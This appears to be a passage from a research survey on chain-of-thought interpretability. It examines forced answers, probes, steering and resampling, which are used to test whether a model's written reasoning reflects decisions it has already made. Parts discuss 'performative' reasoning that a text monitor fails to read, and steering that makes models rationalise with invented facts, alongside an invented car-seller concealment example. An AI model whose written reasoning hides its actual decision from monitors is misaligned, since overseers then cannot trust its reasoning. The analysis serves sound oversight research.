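A model's forced answer can stay the same throughout its reasoning even if the outcome wasn't settled from the start. The model might favour one option with a probability of 0.4 and reach 0.95 after reasoning that could have gone the other way. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found something like this in a model that forecasts real-world events. On 67% of test questions, the model's forced answer matched its most common answer after reasoning, so reasoning concentrated probability on the candidate that already led.

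### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the sentence where a trace reaches its final answer. It forces an answer after every sentence and records the model's confidence, p_i, as the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_{i−1}.

Every trace has a largest rise in p_i, and therefore a boundary, so the evidence for a sharp transition is the size of that rise. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. However, the paper defines p_i inconsistently. The main text uses the probability of whichever first token is most likely, while an appendix uses the probability of the token that starts the final answer. Under the main definition, the largest rise could in principle be towards a guess that the model later drops.

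The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, traces often contained confident guesses that the model later revised. After it, confidence stayed high, and the paper calls the remaining reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it doesn't change the elicited answer.

These results exclude every trace for a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. On the excluded easy questions, the model could give the answer before its first sentence of reasoning, so the reported positions are probably later than an average over all questions would be. The paper's claim that the reasoning before the boundary is meaningful also follows partly from these exclusions, since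 reasoning had to make a large difference in every remaining trace.

The 0.5 requirement should also have removed most traces that ended in a wrong answer, including any in which the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. The stability after the boundary was therefore measured on traces selected partly for ending in a right answer, and it can't show how often later reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one.

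To test the boundary, the researchers corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for the 2025 AIME by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one version, they kept only the text up to the boundary, changed 20% of its numbers and forced an answer. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. In the other version, they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and the model gave its original answer in 95% of runs. When they changed half of the numbers instead, the figures fell to 27% and 72%.

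This shows that forced answers depend much more on the text before the boundary, but the two versions aren't equally severe. Corrupting the later text leaves the original derivation intact, and the answer may appear in several places, whereas corrupting the earlier text leaves no later reasoning to correct the errors. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy the stated answer instead of following the steps again. If the boundary sentence often states the answer, changing 20% of the numbers would alter that answer about a fifth of the time, which could account for around half of the 39-point loss. Corrupting the earlier text and letting the model continue from there would be a better test of whether later reasoning can affect the answer.

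The researchers also trained an attention probe, which combines the hidden states from a window of recent text using learned weights. It classifies each sentence as having no confident guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. The labels come from forced answers, so any errors in the labels carry over to the probe. They trained it on MATH-500 and also tested it on AIME, GPQA and logic puzzles. All figures below are percentages, and the delay is a percentage of the trace.

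| Model and test | Detected | Fired early | Missed | Exact sentence | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92 | 6 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other tests | 69–97 | 3–20 | 0 | 20–23 | 3–23 |
| gemma-4-26B, MATH-500 | 62 | 16 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| gemma-4-26B, other tests | 98–99 | 0 | 1–2 | 0–7 | 25–36 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, other tests | 78–98 | 0–21 | 0–2 | 4–25 | 5–47 |

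The paper describes a detection as a signal within two sentences of the boundary, which is hard to reconcile with delays of up to 47% of the trace. The rates for detection, early signals and misses add up to roughly 100%, so "detected" probably includes a signal at any point after the boundary. If so, the probe usually detects that the model has reached its final answer, but often late.

Stopping as soon as the probe signalled a final guess kept 89% of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on MATH-500 and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Both did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length. The paper doesn't compare the probe with a text baseline, which might do well just by detecting when the model writes down an answer.

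### Whether the later reasoning is idle

According to the paper, epiphenomenal reasoning should not be treated as useless. A check that confirms the answer in one trace might have caught a mistake in another.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) examined paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", in 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B. The forced answer was already right before 42.6% of these checks, and 97% of those checks left it unchanged. The other 57.4% began when the model would not yet have answered correctly.

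Vitenko also steered the model away from such checks at paragraph breaks. On school maths problems, this cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across models of several sizes. The steering vector acted on necessary and unnecessary checks alike.

Zhou and colleagues measured the opposite risk, that a model abandons a correct answer as it keeps reasoning. They identified 379 points at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model would have answered a MATH-500 problem correctly, selecting them without looking at how the traces ended. They then sampled four continuations from each point. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points. A few problems accounted for most of the losses.

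Early stopping can therefore improve accuracy only slightly. On held-out traces, a rule that knew the right answer and stopped each trace at the best point would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A practical rule that stopped when forced answers agreed lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5% for the smaller model and from 77.5% to 61.3% for the larger one. Agreement between forced answers therefore seems to be a poor sign that the model has finished reasoning.

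Average accuracy curves can make long reasoning look more harmful than it is. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers among the smaller model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Zhou and colleagues split this change into two parts. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on the traces that were still running, but the average lost 16.8 points because the traces that had finished, which were mostly correct, were no longer counted.

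### Performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues compared what a model would answer with what its written reasoning had revealed so far. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux (mostly recall of facts) and GPQA-Diamond. At each step they predicted the model's final answer with an attention probe, a forced answer, and a monitor, which was another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reading the text so far.

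The probe is trained on labeled data and uses the hidden states of all the tokens so far. On MMLU, it predicted R1's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe on one token's hidden state reached 31.9%, so the answer does not seem to be available in the same form at every token.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three methods started out much less accurate and improved together. The researchers measured this contrast by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed over the trace. For R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, they differed by 0.435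 and 0.227. Forced answers gave the same pattern, so the contrast isn't just a result of applying a probe trained on MMLU to another test.

*Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, stresses that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, and it does not require the model to state its answer early.

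The monitor doesn't settle whether hidden states reveal more than the text. It was told not to solve the problem and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed which way the model was leaning, so it is a fair measure of what the text discloses. But on a recall question, a capable reader could often predict R1's answer by answering the question themselves. A text baseline that was allowed to do so might close much of the gap on MMLU.

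Considering V also changes how to interpret the GPQA results. Boppana and colleagues see the reasoning on GPQA as genuine because the forced answer improves gradually. In Wang and Zhu's experiments on the same test, 82% of GPT-OSS-120B's free continuations from a tenth of the way through the trace reached the right answer. The two groups used different reasoning settings, but their findings are compatible. The model needs its reasoning to reach the right answer, and on most questions it is likely to do so.

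Expressions of doubt are a limited guide to whether a model is still undecided. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. These traces contained 0.020 reversals or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments track real uncertainty and occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in confidence, but the rate in the consistently confident traces was still almost half that in the others. They also found no consistent link between the timing of these moments and changes in the probe's forecast. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* similarly reports that words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it.

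The probe's forecasts for R1 were well calibrated, so Boppana and colleagues used them to stop traces early, taking the probe's prediction as the answer. According to Goodfire, stopping R1 at 95% confidence saved 67.7% of tokens on MMLU while keeping 96.7% of the original accuracy, and saved 33.4% on GPQA with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, early stopping saved 61.3% of tokens on MMLU and kept 94.9% of the accuracy; on GPQA it saved 26.1% and kept 98.2%. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU. Early stopping saved more tokens where the model could have answered at once.

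### Forced-answer shifts against outcome curves

If forced answers changed whenever the outcome probability did, they could be used to find jumps with little compute. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tests this. For four models on AIME problems and GPQA, it takes one trace per problem, cuts it at up to 128 line breaks and estimates V at each cut from 16 continuations. It then checks how well several signals that need less compute locate changes in V.

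One signal is how much the forced answer shifts from one cut to the next. At each cut, the researchers append "So the final answer is" and record the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens. They compare the distributions at neighbouring cuts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. They call this a probe, although it involves no trained classifier.

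The other two signals use activations. For the logit lens, the researchers took the step that converts the network's final layer into token probabilities, applied it to earlier layers, and measured how strongly each layer favoured the answer the trace eventually gave. The last signal is a direction in the hidden states. To find it, the researchers had another language model write continuations that became more confident, carried on as before or expressed doubt, then averaged the differences in activations between them.

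To measure a signal's error, the researchers took its ten highest-ranked cuts, joined the measured values of V at those cuts with straight lines, and added up the distance between these lines and the full curve. In all eight combinations of model and test, one of these signals had the lowest error. The activation direction alone beat every baseline in seven of the eight. The baselines included even spacing, uncertainty about the next token, and GPT-5.5's ratings of each step's importance, based on the text.

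The margins were sometimes small. On GPQA, the new signals had average errors between 5.94 and 5.99, compared with 6.04 for GPT-5.5. On AIME, GPT-5.5 read the text and found the important steps about as well as the forced-answer and logit-lens signals did.

The paper proves a limit on how far a forced answer can move unnoticed. Let V_e be the probability that the forced answer starts with the first token of the correct answer, and let JS be the divergence between two neighbouring cuts. Then

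|change in V_e| ≤ TV ≤ √(2 × JS),

where TV is the total variation distance. The first inequality holds because the correct first token is one of the sets of tokens over which TV takes the largest difference. The second follows from Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence is 0.005, for example, V_e can have changed by at most 0.1. The reverse isn't true, since a large divergence may mean only that the model has switched from one wrong answer to another.

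The bound also does not cover two answers that share a first token, such as 49 and 420 in a model that writes numbers digit by digit. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* discarded about 9% of its traces because of such collisions, and 57% of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME.

More importantly, the bound doesn't extend to V. Both distributions in the formula describe the next token after the model has been told to answer, and neither reflects what it would write if it continued. Suppose the seller would conceal the leak if forced to choose just before the ninth sentence, "But the buyer asked me directly," and would do the same just after it. The divergence could be zero even though that sentence lowers V from 0.40 to 0.25 by changing what the seller goes on to consider. The reverse happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with misleading hints, where most forced answers switched from right to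 wrong while the success rate of continuations fell by less than one point.

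## Decisions readable before any reasoning is written

Forced answers show what a model would say partway through its reasoning. Several papers report that a probe can predict the outcome even earlier, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Some conclude that the model decides first and writes its reasoning afterwards. In the car sale, this would mean that the seller was going to conceal the oil leak whatever it wrote about honesty in its reasoning.

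A good prediction doesn't establish that much. The argument needs five premises:

1. A probe can read the outcome from the hidden states before the reasoning starts.
2. The reading adds something to what the text of the prompt gives away.
3. Resampling from the prompt shows that the outcome is settled.
4. The signal that the probe reads helps to cause the outcome.
5. The written reasoning does not change the outcome.

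If a text baseline predicts the outcome equally well, the probe may only be recognising kinds of prompt, such as those in which the buyer asks a direct question. If resampling gives a mixture of outcomes, the model has a tendency but hasn't decided. Even a consistent outcome can depend on the reasoning, as when a model reliably solves a problem that it couldn't answer without reasoning.

Six studies from 2026 each bear on part of this argument. None tests all of it on the same prompts.

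### What probes find at the end of the prompt

Some of the strongest results concern tool calls. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup, and recorded whether the model called a tool. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict this decision, using two request sets, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

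The AUROC then dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty. But a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one, so the best possible forecast cannot become less accurate on average as the trace grows. The dip must come from the probe. Its earliest reading always uses the last token of the prompt, while the 5% mark falls on a different word in every trace. The same information may be harder to extract there with a linear probe.

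Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models trained to follow instructions but not specially trained in reasoning. The models answered four types of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows in a short logic puzzle. They subtracted the average hidden state before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, then scored new questions by how closely the model's hidden state pointed in the resulting direction. All hidden states came from the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

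The table covers the two largest models. The last two columns show the percentage of 50 correct responses in which the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version that implied the wrong answer.

| Model and task | AUROC | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Changed by ellipsis | Changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4 / 87.8 | 2 | 70 |
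| Gemma 2 9B, social | 0.996 | 89.8 / 88.6 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sports | 0.956 | 77.8 / 89.0 | 52 | 54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 0.878 | 65.4 / 89.6 | 20 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, anachronisms | 1.000 | 75.2 / 87.0 | 6 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, social | 0.998 | 87.0 / 86.4 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sports | 0.961 | 79.6 / 87.0 | 10 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, logic | 0.778 | 78.4 / 88.6 | 10 | 36 |

Across all five models, the AUROC was above 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic, where reasoning generally helped most. It was also lower in GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried, where it exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms.

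Arithmetic gives the opposite result. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved almost without error when they wrote out the steps. Before the reasoning, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified the final digit 17.9% of the time. Across nine models, the figure ranged from 17.8% to 26.0%. Five of them had the same 17.8%, so it is probably just the share of the most common answer. Once the model was writing its steps, probes identified the final digit at least 93% of the time, often a few tokens before it appeared in the text.

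Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a similar delay when a model chose an action. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. A probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning began, and the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. It was 0.976 when the reasoning ended.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) offers only preliminary evidence from activations. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo examined the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" for 6 of 16 traces that went on to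 recommend walking, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

The oracle's readings were clearer just before the model stated its recommendation, with "walk" for 15 of 22 traces, but by then the model had usually written some text. Those 15 included five of the six traces in which the model was about to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the default and that reasoning sometimes overrides it late. However, the recommendation to drive was about to appear, so the oracle was probably not detecting the outcome at all. The oracle was also sensitive to how the question was worded. Even when its input included the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 2 of 16 traces when Jo asked an open question and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

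*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* uses probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a real-world event will be correct, rather than what the forecast will be. The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, close to their best score later in the reasoning.

The next table shows how far each study supports each premise.

| Study | Readable before reasoning | Beats the prompt text | Settled at the prompt | Signal causes outcome | Reasoning leaves it unchanged |
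|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Partly | Doubtful |
| Cox and colleagues | On most tasks | Not tested | Indirectly, on two tasks | Partly | Partly |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Partly | Not tested | No | Not tested | Partly |
| Mendi and Bent | Barely | Barely | Indirectly | Not tested | No |
| Kudo and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
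| Jo | Unclear | Not tested | Yes, on one question | Not tested | Mostly |

### What the prompt already gives away

Only Mendi and Bent compared the early reading with a text baseline. A classifier using word frequencies in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.631, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across data splits, so the probe's 0.664 is hardly an improvement. They also applied the method to a version of the model trained to give its decision without reasoning first. The probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. The method can therefore detect a decision when one is present, though this was an easy case because the decision was the next token.

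The early probe used short, three-line versions of the conversations, but on full conversations the hidden states did contain a modest signal beyond the text. The baseline used only the prompt, so it is not a fair comparison for the 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. By then the reasoning may state the decision outright, and a classifier that reads that text might do just as well.

For tool calls, much of the decision could be predictable from the prompt alone. Some When2Call prompts include no tools, and others include only tools that don't fit the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their BFCL test by combining requests that no available tool can handle with requests that a tool handles easily. Someone who compared each request with its tool list could predict most of a competent model's decisions. Without a text baseline, an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't show that the model has done more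 than detect whether a suitable tool is present.

The models' accuracy on the yes/no questions allows a rough check of whether the probes detect more than the correct answer. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly. If its errors were evenly split between "yes" and "no", someone who knew the correct answers could predict its answers with an AUROC of about 0.88. The probe reached 0.999, so it must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes. This suggests that it found something specific to the model, although a text classifier trained on the model's past answers might learn to predict the same mistakes. On the logic questions, however, knowing the correct answers would give an AUROC of about 0.90, slightly better than the probe's 0.878.

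The forecasting prompts in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* often include news articles. An 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the answer, but on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore score well above chance just by detecting whether the articles mentioned the answer.

### Why a high AUROC can leave outcomes open

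Suppose half of the questions end in "yes" with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. A perfect reader outputs these probabilities. To find its AUROC, we compare its outputs for a randomly drawn trace that ended in "yes" and one that ended in "no".

The "yes" trace comes from a 0.9 question 90% of the time, and the "no" trace comes from a 0.1 question 90% of the time. Both happen in 81% of pairs, and the reader ranks those correctly. In 1% of pairs both traces are exceptions and the ranking is wrong. In the other 18%, the two forecasts are equal, which counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore

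0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

No predictor that sees only the prompt could do better, but every question can still end in either answer, and one run in ten ends in the less likely one.

Higher scores can also occur when some outcomes are still open. Suppose a share *m* of the questions are coin tosses, and the rest are certain, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no". A perfect reader can misrank a "yes" trace and a "no" trace only when both come from coin-toss questions, so its AUROC is 1 − *m*²/2. The share of coin tosses could then be about 32% at a score of 0.95, 28% at 0.96 and 4% at 0.999.

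Cox and colleagues' scores on anachronisms and social questions are strong indirect evidence that the prompt settled most outcomes. Their scores on sports and tool calls are weaker evidence, and many more of those outcomes could have been undecided at the prompt. Direct evidence requires resampling. Many of the prompts that Kortukov and colleagues tested produced both behaviours, so we can't assume that the prompt settles the outcome.

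Jo resampled from the prompt under five sets of instructions, with the model's reasoning mode on or off. Each combination had 20 runs at a temperature of 0.7 and one with greedy decoding. The model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled runs and in every greedy one. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true probability as low as 0.86, and 17 out of 20 with anything from about 0.62 to 0.97. The outcome was close to settled, but this is only one question. In Jo's first attempt, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to reduce the error, with error rates of 45% to 95%. Most of the apparent improvement came from traces cut off before any recommendation, and it disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

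The forecasting model's answers were much less settled. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports ten runs on each of 296 questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, using an 8-billion-parameter model. On average, the most common answer to a question accounted for only 66% of runs at a temperature of 0.2 and 30% at 2.0. Accuracy hardly changed up to a temperature of about 1.6, even though the runs increasingly disagreed. The paper's claim that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning rests on a 32-billion-parameter model. For that claim, the paper compares the model's forced answers with its most common answer after reasoning, which doesn't show how often the other runs gave a different answer.

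Neither of the two main studies of early decisions resampled from the prompt to measure outcome probabilities. Cox and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and Esakkiraja and colleagues collected one trace per prompt with recommended generation settings. Their labels therefore record one ending per prompt, so an outcome with a probability of 0.6 can get the same label as one with a probability of 1.

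In the other two studies, outcomes look fairly settled even though probes could hardly predict them. Kudo and colleagues didn't resample, and they used greedy decoding when they tested the effect of changing hidden states. But their models solved nearly every problem, so the probability of the right answer must have been close to 1 from the start. During reinforcement learning, Mendi and Bent sampled eight responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight responses earned the same reward. Under a reward for accuracy, this means that they made the same decision. If every prompt were equally settled, the more likely decision would have a probability of about 0.99.

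That figure depends on the temperature. With 16 responses at a temperature of 1.0, only about 3 groups in 16 were unanimous, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. The model was also changing during this training, and its prompts may have differed from those used for the probes. Still, the arithmetic and conversation results both suggest that a model can be almost certain to reach an outcome that isn't readable from its activations at the prompt.

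### What steering can and cannot establish

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to test whether the early signal affects the outcome. They took the model's hidden states before reasoning and computed the difference between the average for prompts that led to a tool call and the average for prompts that didn't. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations to encourage calls, or subtracted it to suppress them, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, out of 100 held-out prompts for each direction. Figures in brackets are for runs without reasoning, which were available only for Qwen3-4B.

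| Model and test | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 (18) | 62 (29) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 (20) | 53 (27) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, though the lowest figure in these results is 11%. As a control, the researchers used vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. These flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction. If the runs used ordinary sampling, the lack of flips also means that decisions on these prompts must rarely have changed from one run to the next. We can infer little about sampled runs if the researchers used greedy decoding.

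The strength of the steering makes the results harder to interpret. Adding the difference once would move the average no-call prompt to the position of the average prompt with a call. The strongest settings added 12 times the difference at every token, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. With reasoning on, adding four times the difference flipped only 6% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions.

If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes whether it calls a tool, that doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide. A strong push towards tool calls could override whatever the model ordinarily relies on.

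Cox and colleagues steered along their probe's direction at every token after the prompt, and compared this with steering along random directions of the same size. The probe's direction always flipped more answers, and the gap was widest in the larger models. But at high strengths, random directions flipped up to about half of the answers, which is what guessing on a yes/no question would produce. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the work, reports in its abstract that steering flipped over 50% of answers, but the later version's abstract reports only that it often flipped them.

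Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely without altering any earlier decision. They describe the direction as a general concept, such as implausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer. When they translated some directions into vocabulary, they found words such as "impossible" and "unlikely". A representation of how implausible a statement seems could well influence the answer, but it is closer to evidence used in reaching a decision than to the decision itself.

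In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal a probe reads may have little effect on the answer. On anachronisms, the probe scored above 0.9, but steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. This may be a limitation of the steering method, but there is no evidence that the signal determines this model's answers.

A better test, which neither steering study ran, would change the hidden states only at the prompt, by no more than they naturally differ between prompts, and then let the model reason without interference. Resampling before and after the change would show how much the outcome probability shifted.

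### Whether the written reasoning changes the outcome

When steering changes a decision, the reasoning often supports the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and called the tool.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify such changes. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, the judges agreed on a label for 58 of the flipped responses. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, tool settings or user intentions. In the other five, it noticed a problem and dismissed it with a weak justification. The researchers describe this as rationalisation. But the model had originally made no call on these prompts, often because no tool fitted or a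 detail was missing. A call then almost has to involve an invented detail or an ignored problem, so the labels partly follow from the flip itself.

Suppressing tool calls had a different effect. The judges agreed on 27 flipped Qwen3-4B responses, and 18 of these mainly showed longer hesitation. In one trace, a user wanted a salon in Pleasanton. The steered model's reasoning dwelt at length on whether the tool also needed the name of the state, and the response ended with a request for more details. Here the decision seems to have changed through the written reasoning.

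The comparison with runs that skip reasoning supports this. At the strongest setting, steering Qwen3-4B worked better with reasoning on in all four comparisons, by as much as 33 percentage points. Steering should have worked about equally well in both modes if the decision had been fixed at the prompt and the reasoning merely justified it. The two modes may differ in other ways, but some of the effect of steering probably comes through the reasoning text. Even without steering, the early probe agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning on only a little over 80% of prompts. The rest could be errors by the early probe or cases in which reasoning changed the likely decision.

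In the yes/no experiments, steering led the model to state false premises in some responses, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the premises were true but the answer contradicted them. In one, the model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement. Cox and colleagues argue that such contradictions show the answer bypassing the written reasoning. However, they also reclassified a random sample of 200 flipped responses to check their judge. The judge had labelled 108 of these as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and only 40 as having true premises and a contradictory answer. Since over half of the sample had both faults, strong steering may simply have damaged the reasoning.

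Their experiments without steering are more informative. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that models often don't need the reasoning. But wrong reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of answers on anachronisms, the task with some of the best early probe results. So even when a probe can predict an answer early, the text of the model's reasoning can still change it. For Gemma 2 9B on sports, the ellipsis changed 52% of answers even though the early probe had an AUROC of 0.956, so that probe can't simply have been detecting an answer the model was ready to give.

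Removing reasoning can also make a model behave unusually. Without reasoning, the model that Mendi and Bent studied spoke at almost every opportunity, interrupting in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, about 13 percentage points more. The content of the reasoning therefore had a modest effect, and having any reasoning at all had a much larger one.

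Kudo and colleagues traced the effect of individual steps by copying hidden states from one arithmetic problem into a run on another. Copying the states of the last written steps often changed the final digit to the first problem's answer, while copying states from the problem statement had little effect. The experiment shows that the model takes its final answer from the written steps, but because they kept those steps fixed, it doesn't show how the prompt shaped them. They argue that their findings are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues, because factual and common-sense questions may need no working, and the early probes also struggled on logic.

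Reasoning seems to matter less for forecasts of news events. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that reasoning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on 4% of questions and led to the same wrong answer on 72%. On the remaining quarter or so, the model moved to a different wrong answer, which doesn't show up in accuracy.

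On the car-wash question, nine of Jo's 105 runs with reasoning on recommended driving, the correct answer, compared with one of 105 with it off. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, so reasoning probably corrected a few answers. Most runs with reasoning still gave the wrong answer, and in one the model briefly considered where the car was parked before recommending a walk.

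## Where probes and resampling disagree

Kudo and colleagues' models almost always solved their arithmetic problems, yet probes at the prompt could hardly predict the answers. In the invented car-sale example, the probe gives concealment a higher probability (0.73) than resampling does (20 of 50 restarts).

The table sorts such disagreements into four kinds. The examples are invented, and all concern the probability that the seller conceals the leak.

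| Disagreement | Example | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe is confident and resampling is split | Probe 0.95; 20 of 50 restarts conceal | The probe tracks the forced answer or recognises a kind of prompt; its training traces came from greedy decoding | Force an answer; compare traces from the same prompt; match the sampling settings |
| Resampling looks settled and the probe is unsure | Probe 0.55; 8 of 8 restarts conceal | Too few restarts; the outcome depends on work the model hasn't done yet; the information is in another layer or token | More continuations; another layer or position |
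| Both agree on the level but place the jump differently | Both rise from 0.2 to 0.8, resampling at sentence 9 and the probe at sentence 12 | Sampling noise; widely spaced cuts; the probe responds only once the decision is in writing | More continuations around both sentences; a text baseline |
| Both are confident, in opposite outcomes | Probe 0.95; 1 of 50 restarts conceals | A different temperature or length limit; a prefix unlike the training data; labels that measure something else | Match the settings; read the continuations; train a second probe on other data |

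A disagreement can have several causes at once. The resampling is worth checking first, because if the measured rate is wrong, there may be no disagreement to explain.

### Errors in the resampled rate

A few continuations can make an open outcome look settled, since eight concealments out of eight are compatible with a true probability as low as 0.69. Small samples can also make a nearly settled outcome look split. Bulut took 148 cases in which one, two or three of four attempts at a maths problem had succeeded, and ran four more attempts on each. After that, 55 cases had at most two successes out of eight and 38 had at least six. The other 55 had three to five, so many of the splits were probably real.

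Locating a jump takes more continuations than estimating a level. Merrill and Srivastava count a change of more than 0.3 as a jump. A change of 0.3 is about three standard errors with 50 continuations per prefix, but only 1.2 with eight. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that testing each step separately also produces many false jumps in a trace with hundreds of steps. They divide the outcome curve into flat segments and accept a jump between two segments only if the true change is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1.

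Resampling was also less accurate near jumps when Bigelow and colleagues spaced the cuts farther apart. With 30 continuations per position, the error of their resampled curves rose from 0.07 with a cut every 4 tokens to 0.16 with a cut every 16, where the curves barely showed the jump.

A limit on the length of continuations can produce a false jump in the success rate measured by resampling. Bulut first gave each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and a small model, Ministral-3, seemed to make sudden breakthroughs partway through its traces. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace. Under the lower limit, the success rate had jumped at the point where the remaining reasoning became short enough to fit. Bulut then compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens, and only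 one of 178 combinations of problem and model still counted as a breakthrough. If a probe trained on full-length traces showed no jump in the others, it would be correct.

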